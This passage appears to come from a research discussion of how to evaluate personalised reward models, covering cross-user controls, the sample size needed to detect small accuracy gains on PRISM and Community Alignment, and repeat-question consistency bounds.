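A second useful control is to predict a user's choices with another user's parameters. Suppose the shared reward and the user's own reward are both 66% accurate, while another user's reward is 62% accurate. The personal part evidently contains information about the user, but estimation errors cancel the benefit, so more data or stronger regularisation might help. If all three were 66% accurate, there would be no sign of a personal preference to recover. For generated text, participants could choose blind between a response adapted to them, one adapted to another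 participant and one based on the shared reward.

The test set must also be large enough to detect a small gain. If two models disagree on 10% of pairs, detecting a one-point difference with 80% probability takes roughly 7,800 independent pairs, and more when many pairs come from the same people. Eldagla and colleagues tested on 15,754 held-out pairs from PRISM and 9,010 from Community Alignment, so they could probably have detected a gain of one or two points but not a gain of a few tenths of a point.

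Finally, researchers should ask each participant some of the same questions again several days later. Dong and colleagues describe the room for personalisation as the gap between a pooled model's accuracy and how consistently people repeat their own choices. On Community Alignment, the shared reward was about 67% accurate. If its annotators were as consistent as the 10 people who repeated their comparisons, a perfect personal model would be 68% to 80% accurate, a gain of 1 to 13 points. Asking each question more than twice would narrow that range.
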